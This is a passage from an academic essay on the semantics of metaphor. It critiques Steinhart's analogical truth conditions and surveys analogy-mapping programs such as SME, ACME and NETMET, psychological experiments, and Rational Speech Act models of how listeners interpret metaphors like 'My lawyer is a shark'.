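Steinhart illustrated the difference between a meaningful metaphor and a true one with "Time is an uncle", which at first seems to mean nothing. He made up a "quasi-Hegelian" story in which spirit divides into time and space, space divides into distance and direction, and time into past, present and future. If we match "emerges from the division of" with "is a descendant of", time and space are siblings, and distance and direction are the children of space. If we also think of time as male, it is the uncle of distance and direction. The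 story makes the metaphor meaningful, but the metaphor is true only if the story is true.

The distinction is useful because we often understand a metaphor without accepting it. But people can make up a story for any metaphor, so it is hard to see how any metaphor could be meaningless. The story also stretches the definition of an analogy, which requires the same relation to hold in S and T. Emerging from a division and descending from a parent are different relations. If f can match any relation with any other, then "a cook fills a kettle" matches "Romeo loves Juliet", with the cook mapped to Romeo and the kettle to Juliet.

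### "Juliet is a kettle"

Even if the relation has to be the same, true analogies are very easy to find. Suppose Juliet occupies a balcony and a kettle occupies a stove. Let S contain only the kettle and the stove, let T contain only Juliet and the balcony, and let f map the kettle to Juliet and the stove to the balcony. The function preserves the relation "occupies", which holds in both S and T, so "Juliet is a kettle" is metaphorically true.

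Steinhart can't reject this analogy for being too small, because some of his own are no bigger. In 1994 he made "Time is a river" true using only the statements "Rivers flow" and "Time flows". In *NETMET*, Steinhart (1995) explained that Socrates is analogous to a midwife because he cares for students as a midwife cares for mothers.

Almost any two things share some relation, so almost every metaphor of the form "a is b" is true and its negation is false. "Juliet is not a kettle" is then false, and so is Donne's "No man is an island", because a man occupies a place just as an island does. "My lawyer is a shark" is true in w1, where Dana is merciless, and also in w2 and w3, where she is gentle, because she occupies an office and a shark occupies a stretch of water. The colleague who replied "No, she isn't" would be wrong however kind Dana was.

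The lawyer metaphor is worth saying, and people learn something about Dana from it. If it is true in w1, w2 and w3 alike, they can't learn from it which of those worlds they are in. This problem remains even if we accept these results and say that "Juliet is a kettle" is true but not worth saying, like some trivial truths that speakers avoid, such as "Juliet is Juliet". Steinhart denied in 2001 that the metaphorical meaning is necessarily true, and the result comes close to implying that it is.

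The problem also affects ordinary mistakes, because of how Steinhart identified metaphors. He held that hearers mark words as literal or metaphorical before working out truth conditions, whereas in Searle's account they must first find the literal reading false. The marking depends on what the community conventionally takes to be true. If people know that Smith is a surgeon, then "Smith is a plumber" goes against what they know and counts as a metaphor, even if the speaker has just mixed up two people called Smith. On this theory the metaphor is also almost certainly true, since surgeons and plumbers both repair things.

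Steinhart was aware of the danger, and *The Logic of Metaphor* has a section on "Trivial Satisfactions of Analogical Truth-Conditions". Two natural ways to strengthen the conditions are to let the context determine the situations and to require a richer mapping.

### Letting the context choose

The kettle analogy works because the condition says "there is an analogy" and allows S and T to be any situations at all. Suppose the context supplies them instead:

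The metaphor "a is b" is true relative to S and T if and only if there is a function f from S to T that preserves relations, with f(b) = a.

In Romeo's speech, S contains the sun and the east but no kettle, so "Juliet is a kettle" is false and its negation is true.

In 1994, Steinhart held that we can evaluate a metaphor's truth conditions only against background assumptions made by the speaker or the interpreter. Steinhart's *The Logic of Metaphor* treats stories and descriptions as contexts for metaphors, and its appendix on intensional semantics includes functions from pairs of situations to truth values. If the pair of situations is an input, the metaphor's truth value depends on which pair we choose, and an irrelevant analogy between other situations doesn't affect it.

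This repair can give the lawyer metaphor the right truth values. Suppose the source fact is that a shark shows no mercy to its prey, and the target fact is that Dana shows no mercy to her opponents. The target situation is part of w1 but not of w2 or w3, so the metaphor is true in w1 and false in the other two.

The repair also helps with Searle's gorilla, because S, like the start of a meaning line, can lie in a possible world where gorillas are violent. Steinhart noted in a footnote to the 1994 article that stories false in the actual world may be true in other possible worlds. But the context has to fix S, or we could support any metaphor by choosing a suitable world.

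The difficulty is that choosing the situations is already most of interpreting a metaphor. Someone who decides that the lawyer metaphor is about showing mercy has already understood it. The analogy adds that Dana's opponents correspond to the prey, but the decision that the metaphor is about mercy has to come from somewhere else, as it does in Stern's theory.

The words around a metaphor do not always supply the right situations either. In Steinhart's analysis of Romeo's line, f preserves only the relation of appearing somewhere. So if the nurse came to the window instead, she would be the sun. And if Paris, Juliet's other suitor, agreed that Juliet was at the window, he would have to agree that she was the sun. But Romeo is praising Juliet, and someone can reject the praise while agreeing that she is at the window. To capture this, S and T must contain more than the facts in the table.

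### Demanding a richer mapping

Requiring f to preserve many relations, as it does in the *Theaetetus* analogy, would exclude "Juliet is the sun" along with "Juliet is a kettle". Steinhart's analogy for the first and the analogy for the second each preserve exactly one relation, so no minimum can exclude only the second.

We could add facts to the Juliet analogy, but we could do the same for the kettle. A kettle contains water and Juliet contains blood. A kettle is heavier than its lid and Juliet is heavier than her glove. The kettle is in a kitchen and Juliet is in Verona. We could continue until Juliet and the kettle shared more relations than students and mothers do in Steinhart's list. In the preface to Wuppuluri and Grayling's book, Wuppuluri remarks that we can always find similarities between dissimilar things.

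Requiring f to preserve a high proportion of the source's relations does not help either. The kettle analogy preserves its only source fact, so it scores 100 per cent, while the *Theaetetus* analogy preserves eight out of ten and scores 80 per cent.

Richness can also give the wrong truth value when the analogy is good. Suppose Dana shares many relations with sharks, such as working alone, moving quickly and frightening people. If she turns out to be gentle with her opponents, the mapping loses only one relation and is still rich. But the metaphor may now be false, because the speaker was using it to say that she shows no mercy. Richness counts every relation equally, even though a speaker usually cares about only one or two.

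The two repairs work better together. The context could limit S and T to what the conversation is about, and a rich mapping within those limits would be evidence of a good metaphor. But we would still need a rule for deciding which relations matter, and the definition of an analogy does not include one.

### Does time literally flow?

Steinhart assumed that the statements about the source and the target are literal. Otherwise, his theory couldn't explain metaphorical truth by means of literal truth. But "Time flows", which he used to make "Time is a river" true, looks like a metaphor itself. Liquids flow by moving from one place to another, but time doesn't move through space.

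If "Time flows" is a metaphor, its truth requires a further analogy involving another fact about time. That fact may be metaphorical too. "Time passes", for example, would be a poor choice because passing is also a kind of movement. The explanation never ends unless the theory reaches a literal fact about time.

The *Theaetetus* analogy has the same weakness. A womb physically contains a baby, but a mind doesn't physically contain an idea. The lawyer metaphor could have the same problem if we based it on sharks attacking seals and Dana attacking witnesses, because sharks attack with their teeth and Dana attacks with questions. "Attack" and "contain" may each have more than one literal sense, but then the source and the target share a word rather than a relation, and f was supposed to preserve relations.

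A better reply is to look for a more abstract relation that holds literally on both sides. Moments come one after another in a fixed order, and so do the places a leaf passes as it floats down a river. Sharks and Dana both harm the interests of others. Such relations avoid the regress, but the more abstract they are, the more things share them. The days of the week and the letters of the alphabet also come in a fixed order, so this relation would make "time is an alphabet" as true as "time is a river".

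### Sour dispositions and blocks of ice

Steinhart did not claim that every metaphor rests on an analogy. In 1994, he excluded "sour disposition", "sweet person", "warm reception" and "cold man". He thought these metaphors depend on facts about perception that nobody yet understood well enough. He also suggested that other metaphors might have truth conditions based on similarity. By 2001 he was more ambitious. *The Logic of Metaphor* includes a section on synesthetic analogies, which connect different senses, and lists "Sally is a block of ice" among the metaphors with analogical truth conditions.

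Sensory metaphors are hard for the theory. Suppose we explain "cold man" by matching two pairs of opposites, hot and cold with affectionate and unaffectionate. One function takes "cold" to "unaffectionate" and "hot" to "affectionate", while another takes "cold" to "affectionate" and "hot" to "unaffectionate". Both take opposites to opposites, so preserving that relation doesn't determine whether a cold man is affectionate or unaffectionate.

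In the *Theaetetus* analogy, "liveborn" and "stillborn" would face the same problem if they were only opposites. The statements about passing a test solve it, because liveborn babies pass one test and true ideas pass the other. For "cold", we could add that people seek out both warmth and affection. This gives the right answer in winter, but in a desert people seek out the shade, and the same reasoning would make a cold man affectionate, even though English speakers call an unfriendly man cold in any climate.

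## How does a program find the analogy?

Steinhart's truth conditions require an analogy between two situations but do not include a procedure for finding one. Psychologists and computer scientists have written programs to find analogies. These programs take two lists of facts, pair up the items and look for the set of pairs that preserves the most structure. Some measure structure in a way that counts against "Juliet is a kettle".

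### Relations before attributes

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure-mapping theory in the early 1980s. It distinguishes relations, which link two or more things, from attributes, which describe only one. An analogy conveys that a system of relations in the source also holds in the target. People ignore attributes that play no part in that system.

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) uses the example of water and heat. A pipe connects a beaker of water to a vial, and water flows into the vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater. Similarly, a bar connects hot coffee to an ice cube, and heat flows along the bar. Water corresponds to heat in this analogy because both flow. It would be a mistake to match water with coffee because both are liquids with flat tops.

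The theory also favours connected systems of relations over isolated ones, a preference called systematicity. The beaker has a greater pressure and a greater diameter than the vial. The pressure causes the flow, but the diameter causes nothing in this description, so the analogy keeps the pressure and drops the diameter. Falkenhainer and colleagues cite experiments in which adults judged analogies sounder when the two sides shared a connected system. Eight-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, also did better at difficult mappings when the source was systematic.

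Systematicity is a better measure than the number of shared relations, because nothing connects the facts that Juliet shares with a kettle. But Steinhart's analogy between Juliet and the sun can rank higher only if we add more facts, such as that the sun's appearance causes the darkness to end and Juliet's appearance causes Romeo's gloom to end. Even then, a high rank would suggest that the analogy is good without showing that it is true.

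### The Structure-Mapping Engine

The Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, is a program based on Gentner's theory. It works in four steps.

1. SME pairs statements that contain the same relation, such as "greater" with "greater" and "flow" with "flow". It then pairs the things that fill the same positions in them. Quantities such as pressure and temperature can match even though they differ. With a set of rules that also counts attributes, the water and heat descriptions produce 14 pairs. Some of them conflict: water matches heat because both flow, but it also matches coffee because both are liquid.
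2. It combines the pairs into the largest consistent sets. No item may have two counterparts, and no two items may share one. If two statements match, the things they are about must match too.
3. It copies facts from the source that are connected to the matched structure but missing from the target. The description of heat did not include a cause for the flow, so SME adds that the coffee's higher temperature causes it. Falkenhainer and colleagues treat such additions as guesses that something else has to check.
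4. It scores each mapping. The one that matches water with heat beats the one that matches water with coffee, because it preserves a larger system of relations.

SME has no other knowledge of water or heat. If we replaced all the nouns with nonsense words, it would find the same mapping.

The program can also produce several interpretations at once. Gentner and Bowdle (2001), in *Convention, Form, and Figurative Language Processing*, give the example "Genghis Khan was a butcher". SME can derive both that he cut meat for a living and that he was a brutal killer, without first rejecting the literal reading. Gentner and Bowdle suspect that the choice between these readings depends on the conversation and on background knowledge, which the program does not have.

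### ACME and the one-to-one rule

The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard took a different approach in their program ACME, the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine. Steinhart (1994), in *Beyond Proportional Analogy*, worked through it with a small part of the midwife analogy, in which Theaetetus is Socrates' student:

| Childbirth | Thinking |
|---|---|
| A mother produces a baby. | Theaetetus produces an idea. |
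| A mother contains a womb. | Theaetetus contains a mind. |
| A womb contains a baby. | A mind contains an idea. |

ACME pairs every fact on the left with every fact on the right that involves the same number of things, even if the verbs differ. This gives nine pairs of facts, four pairs of verbs and seven pairs of nouns, or 20 hypotheses in all. Each hypothesis becomes a node in a network. Positive connections link hypotheses that support each other, such as "mother matches Theaetetus" and "baby matches idea", while negative connections link hypotheses that conflict, such as "womb matches mind" and "womb matches idea". Even this small example needs 106 positive and 64 negative connections.

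Each node has an activation, a number that represents the current support for its hypothesis. The program updates all the activations repeatedly with this rule:

new a = a(1 − d) + E(max − a) + I(a − min)

E is the input from positive connections, and I, which is zero or negative, is the input from negative ones. ACME sets the decay rate d to 0.1, max to 1 and min to −1. Suppose a hypothesis has an activation of 0.2, with E = 0.3 and I = −0.1. Its new activation is 0.18 + 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.30. The updates continue until the activations settle, and the hypothesis with the highest activation for each source item is taken as its match.

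ACME can also give extra activation to verbs with similar meanings and to pairs that matter for the purpose of the analogy. This would help with the lawyer metaphor, but a person has to tell the program which relations matter.

SME forbids two source items from sharing a counterpart. Falkenhainer and colleagues argued that this reduces the number of possible mappings and makes it easy to substitute terms when copying facts. Holyoak and Thagard thought this rule was too strict. In ACME, pairs that compete for the same counterpart only lower each other's activation, so two source items can share a counterpart if the other evidence for it is strong enough.

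In the midwife analogy, a womb produces eggs and a mother produces babies, but the only products of thinking on Steinhart's list are ideas. The strict rule leaves either "egg" or "baby" without a counterpart. The looser rule lets both map to "idea", but then the fact that an egg grows into a baby would become the useless claim that an idea grows into an idea.

For years there was little evidence about whether people ever break the one-to-one rule. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) still defend it, arguing that one-to-one mapping and systematicity are features of a broad range of cognitive processes. The work they cite in support includes some of Holyoak's own.

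### A shortcut, and a surprising atom

Steinhart objected that many of ACME's hypotheses are a waste of effort. A mother contains a womb, which contains a baby, and Theaetetus contains a mind, which contains an idea. Matching the womb with Theaetetus makes no sense because they are at different levels of containment. Four of the seven noun pairs mix levels in this way.

His own program, NETMET, avoids it by using different rules for different relations. It matches "baby" with "idea" because of the verb "produce", then moves up a level on both sides and matches whatever contains the baby with whatever contains the idea. Steinhart compared the sizes of the resulting networks on three analogies:

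| Analogy | ACME: hypotheses | ACME: connections | NETMET: hypotheses | NETMET: connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theaetetus and a mother | 20 | 170 | 4 | 10 |
| An atom and the solar system | 153 | 3,398 | 21 | 134 |
| Newton's and Coulomb's laws | 367 | 11,182 | 26 | 170 |

A smaller network is faster, but it does not guarantee the expected analogy. In the usual comparison, the nucleus of an atom corresponds to the sun. NETMET gave that pair an activation of 0.90, but gave 0.93 to the nucleus and a planet. It also matched the electron more strongly with the debris in a planet's rings than with an asteroid, so its strongest analogy for an atom was a planet with rings.

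The reason is probably the facts that Steinhart entered. His atom has four nested levels: atom, electron cloud, shell and electron. The planet's surroundings also have four, because he divided the rings into subrings and debris. The asteroids around the sun have only three. A less detailed description of the rings might have produced the usual analogy.

### From a cycle to forgotten ideas

Steinhart later gave NETMET a fuller version of the midwife analogy, with 15 facts about childbirth and 11 about thinking. The user first picks a cue, such as the word "idea". NETMET finds the group of facts that contains the cue, and the user selects it as the target. The program then lists analogous groups, and the user selects one as the source. In this case, childbirth is the only candidate.

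NETMET follows ACME's looser rule and maps both "baby" and "egg" to "idea". Under this mapping, eight of the 15 source facts have a match in the target. Steinhart listed five of the matches, including "a womb produces an egg" with "a mind produces an idea". The three he left out are the two containment pairs (mother and womb, womb and baby) and the pair of opposites.

The other seven source facts have no match. NETMET copies each one, replaces the nouns and adjectives with their counterparts and adds the copy to the target:

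| Source fact | Copy added to the target |
|---|---|
| A womb goes through a cycle. | The mind goes through a cycle. |
| A womb ovulates. | The mind ovulates. |
| A womb menstruates. | The mind menstruates. |
| If a womb goes through a cycle, it ovulates and menstruates. | If the mind goes through a cycle, it ovulates and menstruates. |
| If a womb ovulates, it produces an egg. | If the mind ovulates, it produces an idea. |
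| If a womb menstruates, it discards an egg. | If the mind menstruates, it discards an idea. |
| A mother gives birth to a baby. | Theaetetus gives birth to an idea. |

The copies are metaphors, and NETMET interprets them by applying the rules until it reaches literal statements. If the mind goes through a cycle, it ovulates, so it produces ideas, and it menstruates, so it discards ideas. The target already had a rule that the mind forgets the ideas it discards, so the program's partial paraphrase is that the mind produces, discards and forgets ideas.

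All three statements were already on the list about thinking, so the paraphrase adds nothing new about the mind. It also omits the cycle, so it would be true of a mind that produced and forgot ideas at random, although the metaphor would be false of that mind. Steinhart was right to call such interpretations partial and not to treat them as truth conditions.

Copying can also introduce errors. If we added that a mother pays a midwife, NETMET would infer that Theaetetus pays Socrates, who took no fees. SME is more selective because it copies only facts connected to the matched structure, but it would make the same mistake if we wrote that the midwife's help causes the mother to pay her.

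### What people supply

*The Career of Metaphor* (Bowdle and Gentner, 2005) explains how SME would interpret "Socrates was a midwife". In the paper's description, midwives help mothers produce children and Socrates helps students produce ideas. The description also includes the fact that a child develops gradually inside its mother. SME carries this fact over to the students, which yields the interpretation that Socrates helped them realise ideas that had been developing in them all along.

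Gradual development is closer to what Plato's readers usually take from the metaphor than anything about menstruation. But Bowdle and Gentner included it in the facts they wrote for SME, just as Steinhart included the womb's cycle in those he wrote for NETMET. Both programs can only select from the facts they are given, so SME did not identify gradual development as important on its own.

People also supply part of the comparison when they choose the words for the descriptions SME is given. SME matches relations only if they are identical. For "Men are wolves", Gentner and Bowdle use the relation "prey on" in both descriptions, and SME adds that men, like wolves, do it by instinct. But wolves hunt other animals for food, while the men in the metaphor pursue women for sex. Whoever describes both as "preying on" has already noticed the resemblance. Gentner and Bowdle suggest that people often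 have to re-describe relations by dropping the details that differ.

A program that works with pictures also needs symbols. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) discusses CogSketch, which uses SME to compare sketches. SME compares discrete symbolic descriptions of the sketches rather than the shapes themselves.

### Do people compare or categorise?

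SME and NETMET both compare a source with a target. The psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar argued that people instead understand a metaphor by putting the target in a category. In "My job is a jail", the word "jail" refers both to a kind of building and to a wider category of unpleasant, confining situations. The hearer places the job in that category, and the job inherits the category's properties. This explains why "Some jobs are jails" makes sense but "Some jails are jobs" does not.

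Bowdle and Gentner objected that the source alone often doesn't determine the category. "A child is a snowflake" suggests each child is unique, whereas "Youth is a snowflake" suggests youth doesn't last. Glucksberg and others replied that the target helps select the category. Bowdle and Gentner thought this would require hearers to keep too many possible categories in mind, since snowflakes are also white, delicate and wintry.

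They proposed a compromise called the career of metaphor. When a source word is new to metaphor, people compare the target with the literal source. If many such comparisons produce the same interpretation, the word acquires a second, more abstract sense. "Roadblock", for example, now also means any obstacle. People can then place a new target directly in that category without comparing it to the literal source.

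To test this, Bowdle and Gentner used the difference between metaphors and similes. "Faith is an anchor" has the grammar of a category statement, like "Pepper is a spice", while "Faith is like an anchor" has the grammar of a comparison. If the theory is right, people should prefer similes when the source word is novel and use metaphors more willingly as it becomes conventional.

In their first experiment, 16 students saw 16 novel and 16 conventional statements as both similes and metaphors and rated which form was more natural. On a scale from 1 (simile) to 10 (metaphor), the novel statements averaged 2.81 and the conventional ones 4.35. The difference fits the theory, but the students leaned towards similes even for conventional statements. Literal category statements scored 8.99.

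In the second experiment, 32 students pressed a key as soon as they understood each sentence. Their average times in milliseconds were:

| Source word | As a metaphor | As a simile |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 3,245 | 2,871 |
| Conventional | 2,063 | 2,257 |

The pattern reverses as the theory predicts. The result for novel words is firmer, because the advantage of conventional metaphors over similes was statistically reliable across students but not across sentences. The students' written interpretations gave mixed support. Students described the source and target together, as in "Both obsessions and tumors grow inside you", in 33 per cent of their interpretations of novel statements and 24 per cent of their interpretations of conventional ones. But for conventional statements, such interpretations were about as common with metaphors as with similes, which the theory did not predict.

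The third experiment was an attempt to make words conventional in the laboratory. The 48 students read pairs of similes, such as "An acrobat is like a butterfly" and "A figure skater is like a butterfly", and completed a third. Later they rated new statements such as "A ballerina is (like) a butterfly". Their preference for the metaphor form averaged 3.87, compared with 3.52 for source words they had not seen before. Reading literal comparisons, such as "A moth is like a butterfly", had no reliable effect. The shift was small, about 13 per cent of the way to the rating for conventional statements in the same experiment, but the students had seen only three similes per word.

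### Aptness and the later studies

Conventional metaphors also tend to be more apt, so aptness might explain the results. When Bowdle and Gentner asked another 32 students to rate the sentences, the conventional ones averaged 6.54 out of 10 for aptness and the novel ones 4.18. But among the novel sentences, the preference for the simile was stronger for the more apt ones, the opposite of what the category view predicts.

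Other psychologists reached a different conclusion in 2006, after three experiments that contrasted aptness with conventionality. Aptness predicted whether people preferred the metaphor to the simile, how quickly and easily they understood it, and whether they accepted the target as a member of the category. Conventionality was not a reliable predictor. Four later experiments found that some novel expressions work better as metaphors than as similes, and that others may mean different things in the two forms. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the career of metaphor theory, in which every novel metaphor begins as a comparison.

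Experiments with reversed metaphors, such as "Some jails are jobs", favour comparison. Phillip Wolff and Gentner, whose results Bowdle and Gentner report, found that people accepted reversed metaphors as meaningful when they had to answer within 1.2 seconds, and rejected them only when they had more time. If people started by looking for a category, they should reject these metaphors from the outset. Reversed metaphors also interfere with judgements of literal falsity as much as normal ones do, even when the metaphors are highly conventional. These results support SME's order of steps, in which matching has no direction and facts are copied from source to target only afterwards.

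After decades of such experiments, the debate has largely stalled, and some researchers now recommend studying metaphors that don't have the form "A is B". A program's designer may not need to settle the dispute, because both sides accept that a familiar source word can have a ready-made category. "Shark" probably has one, so a program could look up its figurative sense instead of comparing lawyers with sharks. It would need an analogy mainly for new metaphors.

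### Letting a language model write the facts

Language models can now do some of the work that Steinhart and Gentner did by hand. In *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier system, FAME, in which a language model extracts relations between given items and a separate algorithm maps the items. Their own system, YARN, starts from ordinary stories and tries to decide which of several stories is analogous to a given one.

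In one story, Johnny has too many projects, keeps working hard and is offered a raise. The language model first divides the story into events, then gives each event several more abstract labels. It labels "Johnny had too many projects" as "tasks workload" in general terms, "struggle" for its value to Johnny and "main event" for its role in the plot. The model also groups neighbouring events into stages, such as "work overload".

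A separate component compares the labels of every event in one story with those of every event in the other, then builds a one-to-one mapping between events and gives the mapping an overall score. It can match Johnny's workload with the loss of a relationship in another story, because both are struggles and both are main events. YARN chooses the story with the highest score.

Khojasteh and colleagues tested YARN on two collections of story analogies. The abstract labels consistently improved its performance, and the full system matched or outperformed language models that answered directly. This is good evidence that abstraction helps, but the stories were not metaphors. YARN is also given the candidate stories, whereas someone who hears "My lawyer is a shark" has to decide which facts about sharks to consider.

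YARN's labels for each story depend only on that story, so the language model can't choose them to fit the story it is being compared with. There is still some merit in the objection that the model makes the comparison when it labels two different events "struggle", and that the mapping component merely records it. Separating labelling from mapping makes mistakes easier to trace, since a person can read the output of each step.

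Khojasteh and colleagues found that the system still had trouble choosing the right level of abstraction and using causes that a story leaves unstated. Both are serious weaknesses for structure mapping. The mapping finds no matches if the labels are too specific and matches almost everything if they are too general. Without the unstated causes, it lacks the connections that Gentner's theory uses to tell a good analogy from a set of coincidental similarities.

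## What decides which resemblance a metaphor conveys?

Van Dijk's selection function, Hintikka and Sandu's similarity lines, Vogel's senses and Steinhart's analogies all need someone to choose the relevant resemblance first. None of these theories has a rule that explains why "My lawyer is a shark" conveys that she is merciless rather than that she never stops moving. Psychologists first looked for such a rule in how prominent a feature is in people's idea of the source, here the shark, and later in what a speaker might want a listener to learn.

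### Salient in the source

In 1979 the psychologist Andrew Ortony proposed that a metaphor conveys features that are salient in the source and less salient in the target. *Evidence for Relational Selectivity in the Interpretation of Analogy and Metaphor* (Gentner and Clement, 1988) illustrates the idea with "Billboards are like warts". Ugliness is one of the first things people associate with warts, but it is less prominent in their idea of billboards, so the comparison conveys that billboards are ugly. "Warts are like billboards" conveys roughly that warts are prominent advertising. The literal comparison "Billboards are like placards" means much the same in either direction, because the shared features are salient in both.

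Ortony and three colleagues tested the proposal in *Salience, Similes, and the Asymmetry of Similarity* (1985). People had stronger preferences about the order of the terms in similes than in literal comparisons. They also rated the features behind a comparison as more salient in the source than in the target. Literal comparisons showed this imbalance too, but it seemed stronger in similes.

These results don't establish that people use the imbalance to interpret metaphors. Gentner and Clement point out that in one experiment the experimenters had written the interpretations, and that in another the participants rated the features after reading the comparison. Comparing two things can make their common features more salient, so interpreting the metaphor may partly cause the imbalance. The imbalance is also a poor guide to quality. In *An Investigation of the Similarity and Contrast Models*,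 a greater imbalance made comparisons more metaphorical but lowered people's ratings of their quality.

Another difficulty is that the hearer may know nothing about the target. Someone who has never met Dana has no reason to include "merciless" among her features, salient or not. Ortony allowed that a metaphor might heighten a feature of the target, but the hearer first has to know, or guess, that the target has it. A rule for this case has to start from what the speaker could be trying to say about Dana.

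### A speaker with one thing to convey

Kao, Bergen and Goodman (2014) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Formalizing the Pragmatics of Metaphor Understanding*. The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a speaker and a listener reason about each other. The framework's basic version was designed for inferences such as "Natalie Portman speaks no Russian". It fails for metaphors because its listener gives zero probability to every interpretation that the literal meaning excludes, as Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)^2*. On hearing "John is a shark", this listener would conclude that John is a fish, however unlikely that was beforehand.

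Kao and colleagues solved the problem by letting the speaker care about only one feature of John. Let c be the category John belongs to, f a list of his features, each present or absent, and u the category the speaker names. The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who believes that John belongs to the named category and has the features that usually go with it:

L₀(c, f | u) = P(f | c) if c = u, and 0 otherwise

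The speaker, S₁, has a goal g, which is to convey one of the features. The usefulness of an utterance depends on how probable the literal listener would find the true value of that feature after hearing it. Any false beliefs about the rest of John don't count against it:

U(u | g, f) = log Σ L₀(c′, f′ | u), summing over all c′ and f′ with g(f′) = g(f)

S₁(u | g, f) ∝ exp(λ · U(u | g, f))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we still have to scale the results to add up to 1. The number λ determines how reliably the speaker picks the most useful utterance. It is finite because this approach to language treats people's choices as only approximately optimal (*Pragmatics beyond humans*, 2025).

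Finally, the pragmatic listener, L₁, asks which combination of category and features would best explain the speaker's choice of words. This listener doesn't know the speaker's goal and therefore considers all of them:

L₁(c, f | u) ∝ P(c) · P(f | c) · Σ P(g) · S₁(u | g, f), summing over all goals g

### "John is a shark", step by step

Suppose the listener starts out 99 per cent sure that John is a person and 1 per cent sure that he is a shark, and suppose 80 per cent of sharks and 20 per cent of people are scary. The speaker can say either "John is a shark" or "John is a person", and is equally likely to want to convey John's category or whether he is scary. We add the category goal to the model of Kao and colleagues, in which every goal is a feature, so S₁ now depends on c as well. We set λ to 1, so the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener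 would give the right answer.

Suppose John is scary and the speaker wants to convey this. A literal listener assigns a probability of 0.8 to John being scary after hearing "shark" and 0.2 after hearing "person". The speaker therefore says "shark" with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. If John is not scary and the speaker wants to convey that, the two values are swapped, and the speaker says "shark" with probability 0.2. A speaker who wants to convey John's category says "shark" only if John is a shark. The table summarizes these cases.

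| John is | Prior | Says "shark" to convey category | Says "shark" to convey scariness | Prior × average | Listener's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a scary shark | 0.008 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.0072 | 4.3% |
| a shark, not scary | 0.002 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0012 | 0.7% |
| a scary person | 0.198 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.0792 | 47.5% |
| a person, not scary | 0.792 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0792 | 47.5% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.1668. The listener ends up about 95 per cent sure that John is a person. The probability that he is scary rises from about 21 per cent (0.008 + 0.198) to about 52 per cent, and the probability that the speaker's goal was to convey scariness rises from 50 to 97 per cent.

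A belief of 52 per cent is weak for such a familiar metaphor. It is low mostly because λ = 1, so the speaker will often call a harmless person a shark. With λ = 3, the value that Kao and colleagues fitted to their data, the same calculation gives a 94 per cent probability that John is scary and a 92 per cent probability that he is a person.

The example also shows why nobody concludes that John has fins. Practically no people have fins, so a speaker who wanted to convey that John had them would have to be talking about a real shark. The listener dismisses this goal for the same reason as the category goal. When a feature is equally common in the source and the target, as occupying a place is for sharks and people, both utterances convey it equally well, so the listener learns nothing about it from the speaker's choice. The resemblance that made "Juliet is a kettle" true on Steinhart's theory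 therefore has no effect here. The model represents Ortony's imbalance as a difference between two probabilities, and improves on it because the listener doesn't need to know anything about John in particular.

### The fit to people's judgements

Kao and colleagues collected their probabilities from people. They asked 100 participants for the first adjective that came to mind for each of 32 animals, and kept the three most common adjectives per animal. For the shark these were "scary", "dangerous" and "mean". Another 60 participants rated how likely each combination of an animal's three features was in that animal or in a man.

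In the main experiment, 49 participants read short conversations in which a friend asked Bob about a man Bob had recently met. The question was either "What is he like?" or a specific one such as "Is he scary?" Bob replied either literally or with a metaphor such as "He is a shark." The participants then rated how likely the man was to have each feature.

The literal answer raised the ratings for scariness more than the metaphor did, but it didn't change the ratings for the other two features, which the metaphor also raised. After a metaphor, people were more confident about the first feature if the friend had asked about it. The model represents the friend's question through P(g), the probability of each goal. All three goals were equally likely for the vague question, while for the specific one the best fit gave a probability of 0.6 to the goal of conveying the feature in the question.

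The model's predictions correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.6 across 192 items, which means it accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in the ratings. A simple statistical formula that used the same feature probabilities and the same information about the question reached 0.45, or about 20 per cent of the variance. The estimated reliability of the ratings was 0.83, so there was room for a better fit. Kao and colleagues fitted λ and two other parameters to these same ratings, so the 0.6 may overstate how well the model would do with new metaphors.

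The model also gave a probability of 0.994 that the man was a person. That is only slightly above the starting probability of 0.99, but the basic version of the framework would have reduced it to zero. If the speaker and the listener reason about each other for more rounds, the model no longer reliably predicts metaphorical readings, and Kao and colleagues did not know why.

### Rival animals and degrees

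The model's worst prediction was for "He is an ant". The listed features were "small", "strong" and "busy", and the model was much more confident than the participants that the man was strong. Kao and colleagues suspected that people consider what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who wanted to convey strength would have chosen "ox". When they added "He is an ox" as an alternative, the predicted probability of "strong" went down. They could not add alternatives for all the animals, because each had its own three features.

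Mayn and Demberg (2022), in *Pragmatics of Metaphor Revisited*, removed that obstacle by collecting ratings of 20 animals, and of human males, on the same 20 adjectives. They also treated features as matters of degree rather than as present or absent, so that John could be as mean as a typical shark. The degrees participants inferred closely matched the ratings for the animals themselves (correlation 0.93).

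People also drew conclusions from features that an animal conspicuously lacks. If someone asks whether John is loyal, "He is a snake" means no. "He is a sloth" is much harder to interpret, because sloths are known for neither loyalty nor disloyalty, and participants were least certain about answers of this kind. When the question was whether John was weak, they took "He is a sloth" to mean that he was lazy. Mayn and Demberg's model correlated with people's certainty at 0.5, significantly better than the earlier model did on the same data.

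Both studies used men and animals. *Towards a Fully Interpretable and More Scalable RSA Model for Metaphor Understanding* (Carenini, Schaeken and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 Italian metaphors with more varied sources, such as "Dads are umbrellas", and a shared list of 59 features. Its model treated a speaker as more likely to want to convey a feature if that feature was typical of the target. Without this step, the average correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers fell from 0.64 to 0.55. This result is in tension with Ortony's rule, under which a good feature is not prominent in the target. The two are compatible if a good feature must matter for the target without being too obvious to mention.

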